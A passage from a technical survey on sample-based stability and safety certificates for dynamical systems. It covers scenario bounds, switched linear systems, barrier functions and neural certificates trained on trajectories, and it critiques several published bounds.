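For V(x) = |x|², the steepest slope is 2 and the margin hv^(1/n) is 2r. The theorem subtracts this margin from c2 and adds it to c1, so it can show a decrease in V only if 4r is less than c2 − c1, which is less than 1. With ε = 0.001, this condition can be met with four state variables but not with six.

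The threshold v̄ is usually stricter still, because it contains the volume A of the disk, which is proportional to γ^(n−1). For a system with ten state variables and the same constants as the spiral, the threshold would be about 10⁻²⁵ of the volume of D, and a scenario test of that accuracy would take more than 10²⁶ samples.

The spiral is hard to certify by sampling, even with only two state variables. The threshold is 0.024% of the ring's area, so a fixed candidate needs about 57,000 uniform samples with no failures. The spot covers 0.020% of the ring, so about 11 of those samples would land in it, and the test would almost always reject a system that the theorem shows to be stable. An engineer could instead count failures and apply the Chernoff bound, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but would need about 3.3 million samples for an even chance of proving that the spot is below the threshold.

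Taking the root reduces the effect of an uneven sampling measure on the radius bound. In the ten-dimensional example with a log-uniform radius, the density of μ near the outer edge is about 139 times lower than under uniform sampling. The bound on the volume of W is therefore about 139 times larger, but the bound on the radius is larger by a factor of only 139^(1/10), or about 1.6.

Liu and colleagues also prove a version that covers the approach to the equilibrium, by applying the theorem to the band c ≤ V ≤ 2c for every c > 0. Each application shows that V falls to at most five sixths of its starting value, so repeated applications give convergence to the equilibrium. In each band, the pieces of W must be smaller than a limit that shrinks at least as fast as c^(n/2). One round of uniform sampling cannot verify this, because it gives a single volume for the whole region, and the bands near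 the equilibrium are small enough to lie entirely within W. The engineer would have to test ever smaller bands separately, and finitely many tests always leave some neighborhood of the equilibrium untested.

### Comparing each trajectory with a good neighbor

Boffi and colleagues use the same radius but assume more about the dynamics, which makes the proof much shorter. They draw starting states from a distribution on X, record the trajectory from each one, and search for a V that satisfies V̇ ≤ −λV with some margin along all the recorded trajectories. The violation set then consists of the starting states whose trajectories violate the condition at some point.

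For N trajectories and a family of functions with k parameters, they show that the bad starts have probability of order k/N, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the scenario theorem, this result does not require a convex problem, so it covers neural networks with smooth activation functions, but its constants are looser. They use the scenario formula instead in their convex experiment.

To turn this probability into a statement about every state, they assume incremental stability, meaning two trajectories that start a distance s apart are at most ω(s, t) apart at time t. Here ω increases with s, is 0 at s = 0, and never increases with t. They also assume that V(x) ≥ m|x|² for some m > 0, that V is twice differentiable, and that V and V̇ have bounded slopes.

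Suppose the starts are uniform on X and the bad ones have probability at most ε. For any start at least r from the edge of X, there is a good start within a distance of r, or arbitrarily little more. The condition holds at all times along the good trajectory, and the other trajectory stays within ω(r, t) of it. If C is the largest slope of V̇ plus λ times the largest slope of V, then along any such trajectory

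V̇ ≤ −λV + C·ω(r, t).

Far from the equilibrium, V is large enough for the first term to absorb the second. For any η between 0 and 1, V̇ ≤ −(1 − η)λV therefore holds at every state that these trajectories reach, except possibly within distance

R = √(C·ω(r, 0)/(ηλm))

of the equilibrium. (The theorem as printed has a sign error and a misplaced bracket, and this version follows its proof.)

R contains the square root of r, which itself contains an n-th root, so the number of trajectories grows as R^(−2n). This number can be large even when V satisfies the condition everywhere, as it does for the system dx/dt = −x with V(x) = |x|², λ = 1, η = 1/2 and the unit ball for X. Here C = 6 and R = √(12r), so the theorem gives information about some part of the ball only if r < 1/12. With V fixed in advance and β = 10⁻⁶, meeting this bound takes about 2,000 trajectories for two state variables and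 about 855 billion for ten.

Incremental stability is a strong assumption. If X contains the equilibrium and ω(s, t) tends to 0 over time, comparing any trajectory with the one that stays at the equilibrium already shows that it converges. The theorem then shows that the learned V is a valid certificate away from the equilibrium, but it adds nothing about stability. A valid V can still help in designing controllers. Boffi and colleagues used a learned V to build an adaptive controller for a damped pendulum, and it brought the pendulum back to rest under disturbances of unknown strength, including after they increased the disturbance tenfold. Liu and colleagues do not assume that trajectories approach each other, so their theorem does prove something new about where trajectories go.

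They had trained that V on 1,000 trajectories starting at points drawn uniformly from a square. They repeated the training 30 times and tested each result on 1,000 new trajectories. The median upper bound on the share of violating trajectories, at 99% confidence, was 0.459%, its value when none of the 1,000 violates the condition. They also checked 40,000 grid points on a rectangle twice as tall as the square, where the median share of violations was 1.548%. They attribute the difference to points in the rectangle that no trajectory from the square reaches. For this pendulum, the share of violating states by volume overstated the risk to trajectories.

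In another experiment, they learned a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories always approach each other, for a damped Van der Pol oscillator. With more data, fewer states violated the contraction condition, and those that did were closer to the boundary of the sampled region. This agrees with their theorems, which don't cover trajectories that start within r of that boundary.

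Boffi and colleagues' largest experiment used a four-legged robot recovering from a random push, with 16 state variables. With 50,000 training trajectories, the median upper bound on the share of violating trajectories was 1.11%. It was 1.99% when they held back a tenth of the data for testing, as an engineer without a separate test set would have to do. They do not convert these figures into a region of validity. Their smoothness assumptions fail when the feet strike the ground, and the random pushes do not spread the starting states uniformly over all 16 dimensions. Even if both assumptions held, 1.11% of the volume of a 16-dimensional ball is enough to contain a smaller ball with 75% of its radius, so the theorem would give almost no information about the region.

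The conclusion of their paper lists process noise and lower bounds on the amount of data as open questions. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021), which cites their work, studies certificates that must hold under adversarial disturbances.

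## Switched linear systems, where the bound can be converted

For a smooth nonlinear system, turning the size of W into a statement about trajectories takes a Lipschitz constant that samples alone cannot supply. Linear systems need no such constant, because a linear map that shrinks most directions cannot stretch the remaining ones by much. The argument also covers switched linear systems, in which one of m matrices, called modes, acts at each step:

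x(t+1) = A_i x(t), where i can be any of 1, …, m and can change at every step.

Such systems describe, for example, a controller that sends its commands over a wireless channel and sometimes loses its turn.

### The joint spectral radius

Switching between modes that are each stable can make a system unstable. Let A₁ send (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0), and let A₂ send it to (0, 2x₁). Applying either matrix twice gives (0, 0). But applying A₂ and then A₁ gives (4x₁, 0), so a system that alternates between them multiplies x₁ by 4 every two steps.

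The joint spectral radius ρ measures the worst growth rate over all switching sequences:

ρ = lim max ‖A_{i₁} ⋯ A_{i_k}‖^(1/k) as k → ∞,

where the maximum runs over all products of k modes. In the example ρ = 2. Every trajectory converges to the origin, whatever the switching, exactly when ρ < 1. Deciding whether ρ is below 1 is NP-hard even for known matrices, as Rubbens, Wang and Jungers (2021), in *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees*, point out.

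A quadratic Lyapunov function gives an upper bound on ρ. Let P be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and write ‖x‖_P = √(xᵀPx), a norm whose level sets are ellipsoids. If ‖A_i x‖_P ≤ γ‖x‖_P for every state x and every mode i, then ‖x(t)‖_P ≤ γᵗ‖x(0)‖_P, so ρ ≤ γ.

### Fitting an ellipsoid to observed steps

In *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018) look for such a P when the modes are unknown. They draw N states uniformly from the unit sphere, let the system apply a random mode to each, and record the next state y without observing which mode acted. They assume only that they know n, the number of state variables, and either m or an upper bound on m.

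The system is homogeneous, so scaling a state by any factor scales its successor by the same factor. If the one-step condition ‖A_i x‖_P ≤ γ‖x‖_P holds at x, it holds along the whole line through x and the origin, so it is enough to consider states on the unit sphere.

The scenario program finds the smallest γ for which some P satisfies ‖y‖_P ≤ γ‖x‖_P at every sample. For a fixed γ, finding P is a convex problem, so bisection on γ gives the optimal value γ\*. A second program then picks the roundest ellipsoid that satisfies the constraints for a γ slightly above γ\*. P has n(n+1)/2 free entries, so the scenario bound uses d = n(n+1)/2 + 1 decision variables, including γ.

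The bound ε applies to a random pair of a state and a mode. A state is bad if the condition fails there for at least one mode, and each mode has probability 1/m. The share of bad states on the sphere is therefore at most mε, and it reaches mε when the condition fails for exactly one mode at each bad state. If the modes are not equally likely, the smallest mode probability replaces 1/m.

### From most of the sphere to all of it

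Suppose first that P is the identity matrix, so the ellipsoid is the unit sphere. Every mode maps every good state to a point within distance γ\* of the origin. Because each mode is linear, it maps a weighted average of good states to the same weighted average of their images, which is also within γ\* of the origin. Every mode therefore maps the convex hull of the good states (the set of all their weighted averages) into the ball of radius γ\*.

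If this convex hull contains a ball of radius δ < 1, then for any unit vector x the point δx lies in the hull, so ‖A_i(δx)‖ ≤ γ\*. Dividing by δ gives ‖A_i x‖ ≤ γ\*/δ at every state, good or bad.

Kenanian and colleagues prove that for a given share of bad states, δ is smallest when the bad states form a cap, the part of the sphere that a flat cut slices off. By linearity, x is bad whenever −x is, so the worst case is two opposite caps, where δ is the distance from the origin to either cut.

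When P is not the identity, a change of coordinates turns its ellipsoid into a sphere, but this can enlarge the share of bad states by a factor of up to

κ(P) = √(det P / λ_minⁿ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of P. The theorem then states that, with confidence 1 − β,

ρ ≤ γ\*/δ, with δ = √(1 − I⁻¹(mεκ(P); (n−1)/2, 1/2)).

The bound also multiplies γ\* by a factor slightly above 1, which can be as close to 1 as the engineer likes. I⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized incomplete beta function. I⁻¹(s; (n−1)/2, 1/2) is the squared radius of the rim of each of two opposite caps that together cover a share s of the sphere. For two state variables, δ is cos(πs/2), and for three it is 1 − s. If mεκ(P) is 1 or more, the bound is infinite.

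When γ\*/δ < 1, all trajectories converge, from every starting state and for all time, so the result involves no horizon, initial distribution or density ratio. The modes need to be random only while the engineer collects data. Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2025) note in *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme* that the guarantee also covers switching sequences chosen in any other way.

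The result also applies to safety. The proof limits the growth of ‖x‖_P, so if γ\*/δ ≤ 1, each ellipsoid ‖x‖_P ≤ r is invariant. If, for some r, the ellipsoid contains all initial states and no unsafe states, then ‖x‖_P − r is a barrier certificate.

### How much a small bad set can hide

Kenanian and colleagues warn that a function can decrease on nearly all of its level set while almost all trajectories diverge. Their example has one mode, which multiplies the first coordinate by 0.14 and the second by 1.35. The length of the state grows only on two arcs of the circle, centered on the second axis, yet every trajectory diverges unless it starts on the first axis. They add that changing the unstable factor can make the arcs arbitrarily small.

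The theorem limits how fast such a system can diverge. With the factor 1.35, the arcs cover 47% of the circle, and setting γ\* = 1 and s = 0.47 in the formula for two state variables gives ρ ≤ 1.356, just above the true value of 1.35. The arcs shrink to 2.9% of the circle only when the factor falls to 1.001, and the bound is then 1.00102. In a linear system, a small violation set therefore allows only a slow instability, which a fitted γ\* slightly below 1 rules out. In the interval with the hole at 0.5, by contrast, a violation set of length 0.00001 allowed a jump straight into the unsafe region.

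### The cost in samples

The table gives the number of samples needed to prove stability with γ\* = 0.9, six modes, β = 0.05 and κ(P) = 1, which is the best case.

| State variables n | Largest tolerable share of bad states | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.7% | 160 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 2,720 |
| 6 | 0.58% | 31,500 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 2.6 million |

Doubling the number of modes doubles the number of samples required. The dimension has a much larger effect, because in high dimensions a cap can be wide even if it covers a tiny share of the sphere. A growth rate close to 1 also requires many more samples. With four state variables, γ\* = 0.99 requires about 85,000 samples instead of 2,720.

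Convexity reduces this loss. If the caps have angular radius θ, the cuts lie at distance cos θ from the origin, so δ is about 1 − θ²/2. The loss is proportional to θ², whereas in the ball argument for smooth systems it was proportional to the radius.

In their main experiment, Kenanian and colleagues used a system with four state variables, six modes and ρ = 0.918. Averaged over ten runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence first fell below 1 at N = 5,820, the largest dataset they tried. With κ(P) = 1 and γ\* = 0.918, the formula gives about 3,650. The experiment needed more data because its ellipsoid was not a sphere, and perhaps also because γ\* was above 0.918, since ρ can be smaller than the growth factor of the best ellipsoid.

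They also tested the confidence level on 10,000 random systems with two to seven state variables, two to six modes and 30 to 1,000 samples. The bound was at least the true ρ in 9,921 cases (99.2%), compared with the guaranteed 95%. Some of these successes are automatic because small datasets can produce an infinite bound, which counts as correct. With seven state variables and 30 samples, the bound is always infinite.

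Observing l consecutive steps per sample, instead of one, can loosen the upper bound on ρ but tightens the lower bound. The condition then applies to products of l modes, of which there are up to mˡ, so the share of bad states can be mˡε. The lower bound becomes ρ ≥ γ\*/n^(1/(2l)), which holds with certainty. For four state variables (n = 4), the divisor falls from 2 at l = 1 to 1.26 at l = 3. In the experiment, one-step data gave the best upper bounds and longer runs gave the best lower bounds.

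In another example, a controller shares a wireless channel with other users and can act only in the time slots it receives. Without control the system is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 1.1. After about 500 samples the upper bound fell below 1, which certified stability at 95% confidence.

### Sampling to suit the ellipsoid

The factor κ(P) can undo much of this. With five state variables, an ellipsoid whose longest axis is twice as long as the other four has κ(P) = 16, so the engineer needs 16 times as many samples for the same δ. Kenanian and colleagues provide another estimate of the bad share that sometimes gives a finite bound when this one is infinite.

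Vuille and colleagues reduce κ(P) by changing the sampling measure. If the engineer draws states uniformly in coordinates where the ellipsoid is a sphere, κ(P) is 1. The samples should therefore match the shape of the Lyapunov function, whereas for a bound on trajectories from a fixed μ they should resemble the states that trajectories visit. The function's shape is unknown at first, so in earlier work the same group fitted an ellipsoid to a first dataset and used it to choose the coordinates for a second.

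Vuille and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent to search for the coordinates that minimize the average log κ(P). They also propose a heuristic that adds one sample at a time, refits the ellipsoid to all the data so far and moves the coordinates toward it. Both methods compute the certificate from a final batch of samples drawn after the coordinates are fixed, so the theorem applies even if the coordinates are poorly chosen.

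They tested these methods on a network of agents whose links switch among three unknown patterns, and asked whether the agents reach agreement. This is a stability question with five state variables and three modes. Certifying it with 95% confidence took:

| Sampling method | Samples |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 5,400 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 2,200 |
| Two datasets | 1,600 |
| Heuristic | 600 |

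If the new coordinates are good enough, the engineer can also fix P as the identity and fit only γ. This leaves one decision variable, so ε is about 3/N at β = 0.05. Fitting all 15 entries of P gives about 22/N, even with the sharper theorem below.

### Other templates and noisy data

In Kenanian and colleagues' method, the constraints of the second program contain γ\*, which is computed from the same samples, but the scenario theorem for convex programs assumes that each constraint does not depend on the rest of the data. Berger, Jungers and Wang (2021), in *Chance-constrained quasi-convex optimization with application to data-driven switched systems control*, treat γ and P in a single program that is linear in P once γ is fixed. They prove that at most d of its sampled constraints determine the optimum, where d counts only the entries of P, and extend the scenario theorem to such programs.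 The resulting bounds on ρ are also tighter.

Some stable switched systems have no quadratic Lyapunov function that works for all modes, so Rubbens and colleagues use sum-of-squares polynomials of higher degree. The argument with caps does not carry over directly, and they replace it with a sensitivity argument, which they first develop for ellipsoids. With all states and modes included, the optimum depends on at most n(n+1)/2 + 1 constraints. If N is large enough, with high probability each of these constraints has a sample with the same mode close to it on the sphere. Moving these samples to the constraints' positions changes the fitted growth factor by an amount that depends on the distance, the largest norm of any mode and how elongated the ellipsoid is. The engineer also has to estimate the largest norm from data.

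In many applications only certain switching sequences can occur. *Learning stability guarantees for data-driven constrained switching linear systems* (2022) addresses this case, and Banse, Wang and Jungers (2022) combine several Lyapunov functions to handle it in *Black-box stability analysis of hybrid systems with sample-based multiple Lyapunov functions*. Wang and Jungers (2021), in *Data-driven control of switched linear systems with probabilistic stability guarantees*, design a feedback controller without knowing the modes or which one is active.

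Measurement noise is harder for these methods to handle, because the program imposes the condition at every sample and one corrupted observation can raise γ\* above 1. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) compares fitting the ellipsoid directly to noisy data with first estimating the modes. The second method uses half of the data to estimate the m matrices and the other half to bound how often their predictions miss by more than a chosen tolerance. It then finds the best ellipsoid for the estimated modes, adds a margin for the tolerance and the noise, and divides by δ as before. Identifying the modes is NP-hard in general, but the guarantee doesn't require a good estimate. A poor one fails the test on the held-out data or gives a useless bound.

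On a network problem with five state variables, three modes and measurement noise of standard deviation 0.001, the method that estimates the modes needed about 800 samples to certify stability at 95% confidence. The direct method needed about 2,200. When one observation in 250 had noise a thousand times larger, the direct method gave no useful bound, but the method that estimates the modes still certified stability because its estimation step discards the samples that fit worst.

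They also improve the direct method. Noise can hide a violation at x by making the next state look shorter than it is. But the same noise makes the next state of −x look longer, so the violation is still visible in at least one of the two. Doubling ε therefore accounts for the noise, provided the noise is independent of the state. An earlier bound added a term for the worst possible noise, which more data could not reduce. With noise of up to 0.1, that bound never certified stability, while the new one did at about 7,500 samples.

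### Sampling systems instead of states

Convexity can also turn a violation probability directly into the probability that a system is unsafe. *Probabilistic stabilizability certificates for a class of black-box linear systems* (Fabiani, Margellos and Goulart, 2021) considers a single linear system with control inputs whose matrices depend on an unknown parameter, such as the link strengths in a network. The samples are parameter values instead of states.

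A convex polytope is controlled invariant if some controller can keep every trajectory that starts in the polytope inside it. For a linear system, this holds exactly when each corner has an allowed input that sends it back into the polytope. Any other state in the polytope is a weighted average of corners, and the same average of their inputs keeps it inside. For each sampled parameter, a linear program can therefore cover all states in the polytope and all future times by checking finitely many corners.

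Fabiani and colleagues' ε bounds the probability that the fitted inputs, which are affine functions of the parameter, fail for a new parameter value. If the real system's parameter comes from the same distribution as the samples, then with probability at least 1 − ε every trajectory that starts in the polytope stays there forever. The guarantee has no factor of T, because each sample tests a whole system. It depends on how well the parameter distribution describes the real system, and the controller must learn the parameter's value at run time.

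### Where the argument fails for nonlinear systems

Several steps of Kenanian and colleagues' proof do not apply to a general nonlinear map. Without homogeneity, samples on one sphere give no information about states closer to the origin or farther from it, so the engineer must sample the whole region.

Averaging also fails in the interval example. There, f maps 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.6 to 0.55. If f preserved averages, it would map 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6, to 0.5, but it maps 0.5 to 2. The values of f at the good states around the hole therefore don't constrain its values inside the hole.

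Homogeneity without linearity is not enough to convert the bound. Consider a map of the plane that halves the length of a state and its angle to a fixed axis, except in a thin cone around that axis, where it multiplies the state by 10. The map is homogeneous and shrinks states in almost every direction, but every trajectory enters the cone, stays there and diverges. A system that switches between linear modes according to its state can behave similarly. The theorem excludes such systems by assuming that every mode has a positive probability at every state. A mode that acts only in a thin cone would rarely appear in the data.

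The factor m relies on the same assumption. If the disturbance varies continuously, each particular value has probability zero, so a small ε no longer limits the share of states at which some disturbance breaks the condition.

Near an equilibrium, a smooth map is almost linear, and the argument could be adapted there if the engineer knew enough about the system to bound the nonlinear remainder.

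## Sampling initial states and whole trajectories

The scenario bound on μ(W) concerns one random state, and extending it to a whole trajectory requires extra knowledge of the system. An engineer can avoid this step by sampling whole trajectories. Each sample is an initial state drawn from μ0 and the T-step run that follows it. A sample counts as one violation if the certificate fails anywhere along the run. The scenario bound then limits the chance that a new run contains a violation. If conditions 1 and 2 hold at every state, any run that becomes unsafe contains a violation, so the bound also limits the chance of becoming unsafe within T steps.

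This bound has no density ratio and no factor of T, because each sample covers every state that one trajectory visits. In the interval with the hole at 0.5, 2,995 uniformly drawn states all miss the hole with probability 97%, but a single run of 18 steps always enters it. If the engineer fixed B in advance, the formula for a fixed candidate applies to runs as it does to states. Fitting B to the runs themselves requires more theory.

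### Sampling only the starting condition

When the engineer knows f, sampling the starting states without running the system can be enough. Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, sample only condition 1, that B ≤ 0 on the initial set, and prove the other conditions at every state. Their hybrid systems move continuously within a mode and can jump between modes. One example is a pair of tanks whose flow follows a different law once the level in the second tank passes a threshold.

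Each mode has its own B. Within a mode, dB/dt + λB ≤ 0 must hold for a fixed number λ and every permitted disturbance, so e^(λt)B(x(t)) never increases. At a jump, the new value of B may be at most σ times the old one, where σ ≥ 0. A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore keeps B ≤ 0 through any number of jumps and never becomes unsafe.

Xue and colleagues prove these conditions by covering the relevant states with boxes. They compute the lowest and highest value of each polynomial term within a box, which gives linear constraints on the coefficients of B that are sufficient for the conditions to hold throughout the box. This method requires a formula for f, and large boxes make the constraints stricter than necessary.

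The violation probability is then the chance that a random start has B > 0. All other starts are safe forever, so the chance that a trajectory from a random start is ever unsafe is at most the violation probability, over any length of time. Each sample takes only one evaluation of B.

Relaxing condition 1 helps when no function in the template satisfies all the conditions. Xue and colleagues study a pendulum whose two coefficients can vary between 0.9 and 1.1. When they required B ≤ 0 on the whole initial set, their linear program had no solution. When they imposed the condition only at 10,000 sampled starts, with a slack variable, they found a B that was positive at 180 of them. The certificate doesn't show whether those 180 starts are safe or unsafe.

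Some of the reported values of ε are too small. With k violating samples out of N and L = ln(1/β), their formula is

ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / N.

For the pendulum, with β = 10⁻¹², this gives 0.031, but the reported value is 0.021, which is what the formula gives without its square root. The formula also assumes that the samples determine only one variable, the slack, whereas the program fitted all the coefficients of B to the same samples. In an example with 101 state variables, none of the 10,000 samples violated the condition, and the reported ε is 0.003. The program had 203 variables, and the scenario theorem gives about 0.03 when it counts them all. Checking the fitted B on 10,000 new initial states would take almost no computation, and if none of them violated the condition, the bound of 0.003 would be correct.

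For the tank system, Xue and colleagues also used a solver to check one of their certificates on the entire initial set. The certificate held everywhere, so the system is safe from every initial state and the statistical bound is no longer needed.

### One run is one sample

Without a formula for f, the one-step condition also has to come from data. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, test a barrier function h that the engineer supplies, with the sign reversed so that h ≥ 0 means safe. They draw a start and a setting for the controller, such as the robots' goal positions, run the system for K steps and record every transition from one state to the next. A scenario program with one variable finds the largest γ for which

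h(x(k+1)) ≥ γ|h(x(k))|

at every recorded transition. If γ ≥ 0, none of these transitions ended in an unsafe state. According to their theorem, a new random run then stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The conclusion is about whole runs, but N counts individual transitions. In their main example, Akella and Ames simulated three robots that drive to random goals without coming too close to each other. They recorded 100 runs of 100 steps each, took N = 10,000 and obtained ε = 0.0014 at β = 10⁻⁶.

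This ε is too small. Suppose that 1% of runs contain one unsafe transition. All 100 recorded runs are then safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and when they are, the method wrongly certifies that at most 0.14% of runs fail. The stated chance of such an error is only one in a million.

The proof fails because transitions from the same run are not independent, and because the share of bad transitions is not the share of bad runs. If 1% of runs contain one bad transition in 100 and the rest contain none, only 0.01% of transitions are bad. Even with 10,000 independent transitions, we could conclude only that the chance of a run failing is at most K times ε, or 0.14. Counting each run as one sample gives almost the same bound, 0.13. The error also grows with run length. When Akella and Ames moved to four robots and 200 steps, their ε fell to 0.0007, although staying safe for 200 steps is harder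 than for 100.

The method needs only a small change. If each run contributes a single constraint, from the transition with the smallest ratio of h(x(k+1)) to |h(x(k))|, the samples are independent and the violation probability is the probability that a random run violates the certificate. With β = 10⁻⁶, reaching ε = 0.0014 then takes about 9,900 safe runs.

The estimated failure rate of the simulated robots over 50,000 new runs was close to 0, far below the corrected bound of 0.13. On the physical robots, one of 100 runs broke the distance limit, and γ was correctly negative. For a four-legged robot avoiding obstacles, the reported ε was 0.0019, based on 50 runs of 150 steps, but 50 safe runs support a bound no tighter than 0.24 at the same confidence.

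### Learning a certificate from whole runs

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, treat each run as one sample from the start. They train a neural network B on N runs and bound the chance that it fails on a new one. Conditions 1 and 2 are the usual ones, and the one-step condition is

B(x(k+1)) − B(x(k)) < (1/T)(inf B over Xu − sup B over X0), for k = 0, …, T − 1.

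The bracket is the lowest value of B on the unsafe set minus its highest value on the initial set. This is the finite-horizon certificate, with the allowed rise per step set to 1/T of this difference.

A run violates the certificate if any of its T steps breaks the condition. Such a run may still be safe, because B can rise too fast at one step and fall at the next.

The scenario theorem for convex programs does not apply here, because training a neural network is not a convex problem and the number of weights is a poor guide to how many runs determine the result. Rickard and colleagues instead use a compression set, a subset of the runs that is enough for the algorithm to return the same certificate. The smaller this subset, the more runs remain to test the certificate.

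This gives a bound as follows. A certificate trained only on k runs chosen in advance does not depend on the other N − k runs. If its violation probability exceeds ε, it holds on all of those other runs with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The engineer does not know in advance which k runs will matter, so we multiply this probability by C(N, k), the number of possible choices. The size k is also unknown, so we divide β equally among its N possible values. With N = 1,000, β = 10⁻⁵ and k = 15, this argument gives ε = 0.091.

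Rickard and colleagues apply a sharper theorem that Campi and Garatti published in 2023. It defines ε(k, β, N) as the solution between k/N and 1 of

(β/2N) Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᴺ + (β/6N) Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᴺ = 1,

where the first sum runs over m from k to N − 1 and the second from N + 1 to 4N. For small β the second sum is negligible, and the equation is close to

C(N, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = β/(2Nε).

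The left side is the chance of exactly k failures in N independent runs when each fails with probability ε. The bound is therefore roughly the failure rate at which seeing as few as k failures would be extremely unlikely. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵ it grows with the compression set as follows:

| Runs in the compression set | ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.158 |

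The state dimension and the network size do not appear in the formula, so they can matter only by making the compression set larger.

The theorem's main condition on the training algorithm is called preference. If a subset of the data does not reproduce the certificate, adding another run to the data must never turn it into one that does. The theorem also requires that no single trajectory has positive probability.

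### How training keeps the compression set small

The algorithm of Rickard and colleagues builds the compression set during training, as a list of runs that starts empty. The loss of a run measures how far its worst step exceeds the allowed rise. The algorithm usually adjusts the network to reduce the loss of the worst run on the list. If another run has a larger loss, the algorithm ignores it as long as the same adjustment would reduce that loss too. If reducing that loss requires an adjustment in an opposing direction, the algorithm makes that adjustment instead and adds the run to the list.

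They describe this as a constructive form of Pick-to-Learn, a general procedure from 2023. Pick-to-Learn trains a model on a small subset of the data, adds the example the model does worst on, and retrains, repeating until the model does well enough on all the remaining data.

If training stops with a loss above zero, the certificate fails on some of the runs. An outer loop then discards the runs on the list, trains again on the others and repeats until the loss is zero. The discarded runs stay in the compression set, because the final certificate depends on which runs the algorithm removed. Discarding runs to improve the fit therefore increases k and weakens the bound.

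The argument requires an algorithm that changes its certificate whenever a run on which that certificate fails is added to the data. Adding such a run then also changes the compression set, and the theorem bounds the chance of that change by ε(k, β, N). A run can become unsafe only if the certificate fails on it, so with confidence 1 − β, the chance that a new run becomes unsafe within T steps is at most ε(k, β, N).

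This corollary requires Conditions 1 and 2 to hold exactly. In practice, Rickard and colleagues enforce them on a dense set of points, which requires no access to f. An engineer who wants the full guarantee would have to prove that both conditions hold for the trained network.

The same theorem covers certificates for reaching a goal set within T steps, and for reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe set. It also covers random disturbances, as long as they are drawn independently for each run. The probability then averages over both the initial state and the disturbances.

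### Behavior between observations

A system in continuous time can break the certificate's condition between two observations. In a later paper, Rickard and colleagues handle this with a safety margin. They observe each run at times t₁, …, t_M and estimate dB/dt between neighboring observations as the change in B divided by the elapsed time. The estimate must stay below the allowed rate, which is the gap divided by T, by at least

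d = α · s_max · τ,

where τ is the longest time between observations, s_max is the highest speed, and α is a Lipschitz constant of dB/dt, calculated as in the theorem on almost Lyapunov functions.

The margin is sufficient because the state moves by at most s_max · τ between observations, so dB/dt can differ from its average over that interval by at most α times this distance. If the estimates on a new run meet the condition with this margin, the run satisfies the condition at every moment. The bound ε(k, β, N) therefore applies to complete continuous runs.

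The margin limits how sparse the observations can be. When a run settles at an equilibrium, B stops changing, so the estimated rate is 0 and d must be smaller than the allowed rate. Suppose the gap is 1, T is 10 and α · s_max is 2. The allowed rate is 0.1, so τ must be below 0.05, which means more than 200 observations per run. Doubling the horizon with the same gap halves the allowed rate and quadruples the number of observations needed.

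The engineer again needs Lipschitz constants, and the one for f is no easier to estimate from data. But these constants only have to cover gaps in time, which has one dimension, whereas methods that sample states have to cover gaps in the whole state space.

### Checking safety directly

An engineer who has N runs can simply look at whether each one became unsafe, without any certificate. If r of them did, the chance that a new run becomes unsafe is at most the ε that solves

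Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summing over i from 0 to r.

With β = 0.05, 299 safe runs give ε = 0.01. If one run is unsafe, reaching the same ε takes 473 runs in total. This test requires no training, places no conditions on any function, and is valid for any f.

A certificate can't be expected to give a tighter bound than direct testing. It fails on every run that becomes unsafe, and possibly on some safe ones too, so its violation probability is at least as large as the probability of an unsafe run, which direct testing bounds. Training also leaves fewer runs for testing, since those in the compression set no longer count as tests.

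Rickard and colleagues compare the two approaches. The table gives averages over five repetitions, each with 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵. The first three rows and the last row are for the same system, which has two state variables and a horizon of 100 steps.

| Property | ε with a certificate | ε from direct testing | Time for the certificate | Time for direct testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 0.026 | 0.011 | 15,915 s | 2.5 s |
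| Safety | 0.044 | 0.011 | 7,490 s | 6.0 s |
| Reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe set | 0.035 | 0.011 | 14,924 s | 6.0 s |
| Safety, eight state variables | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.28 s | 2.3 s |
| Safety, with some unsafe runs | 0.387 | 0.038 | 32,360 s | 4.4 s |

The eight-variable example has a better bound than the two-variable examples, and its certificate took a fraction of a second to train. Its initial and unsafe sets are probably easy to separate, so the algorithm needed very few runs to determine the certificate. In the two-variable system, trajectories move toward the unsafe set before turning away.

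In the last row, about 1.3% of new runs became unsafe, and direct testing gives an upper bound of 3.8%. The certificate's bound is 38.7%, because the algorithm had to discard many runs before the loss reached zero. The formula implies that the compression set contained roughly 300 of the 1,000 runs. The result is still unusual, since methods that seek a valid certificate for a deterministic system cannot return one when some initial states are unsafe.

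Setting data aside for a test would often give a better bound than compression. If the engineer trains on 500 runs and the certificate holds on the other 500, the fixed-candidate formula gives ε = 0.023 at β = 10⁻⁵, which is smaller than the certificate bounds in four of the five rows. In the first three rows, the trained certificates held on all the additional runs that Rickard and colleagues generated, so passing such a test seems likely if 500 runs are enough for training. Compression is more useful when runs are too expensive to set aside.

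Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing is a valid alternative if the engineer wants only the probability. They argue that a certificate is useful in itself because it translates a property of trajectories into a function of the state, and they see it as a first step toward designing controllers. They also find that the two bounds differ only marginally for large N when the system is safe.

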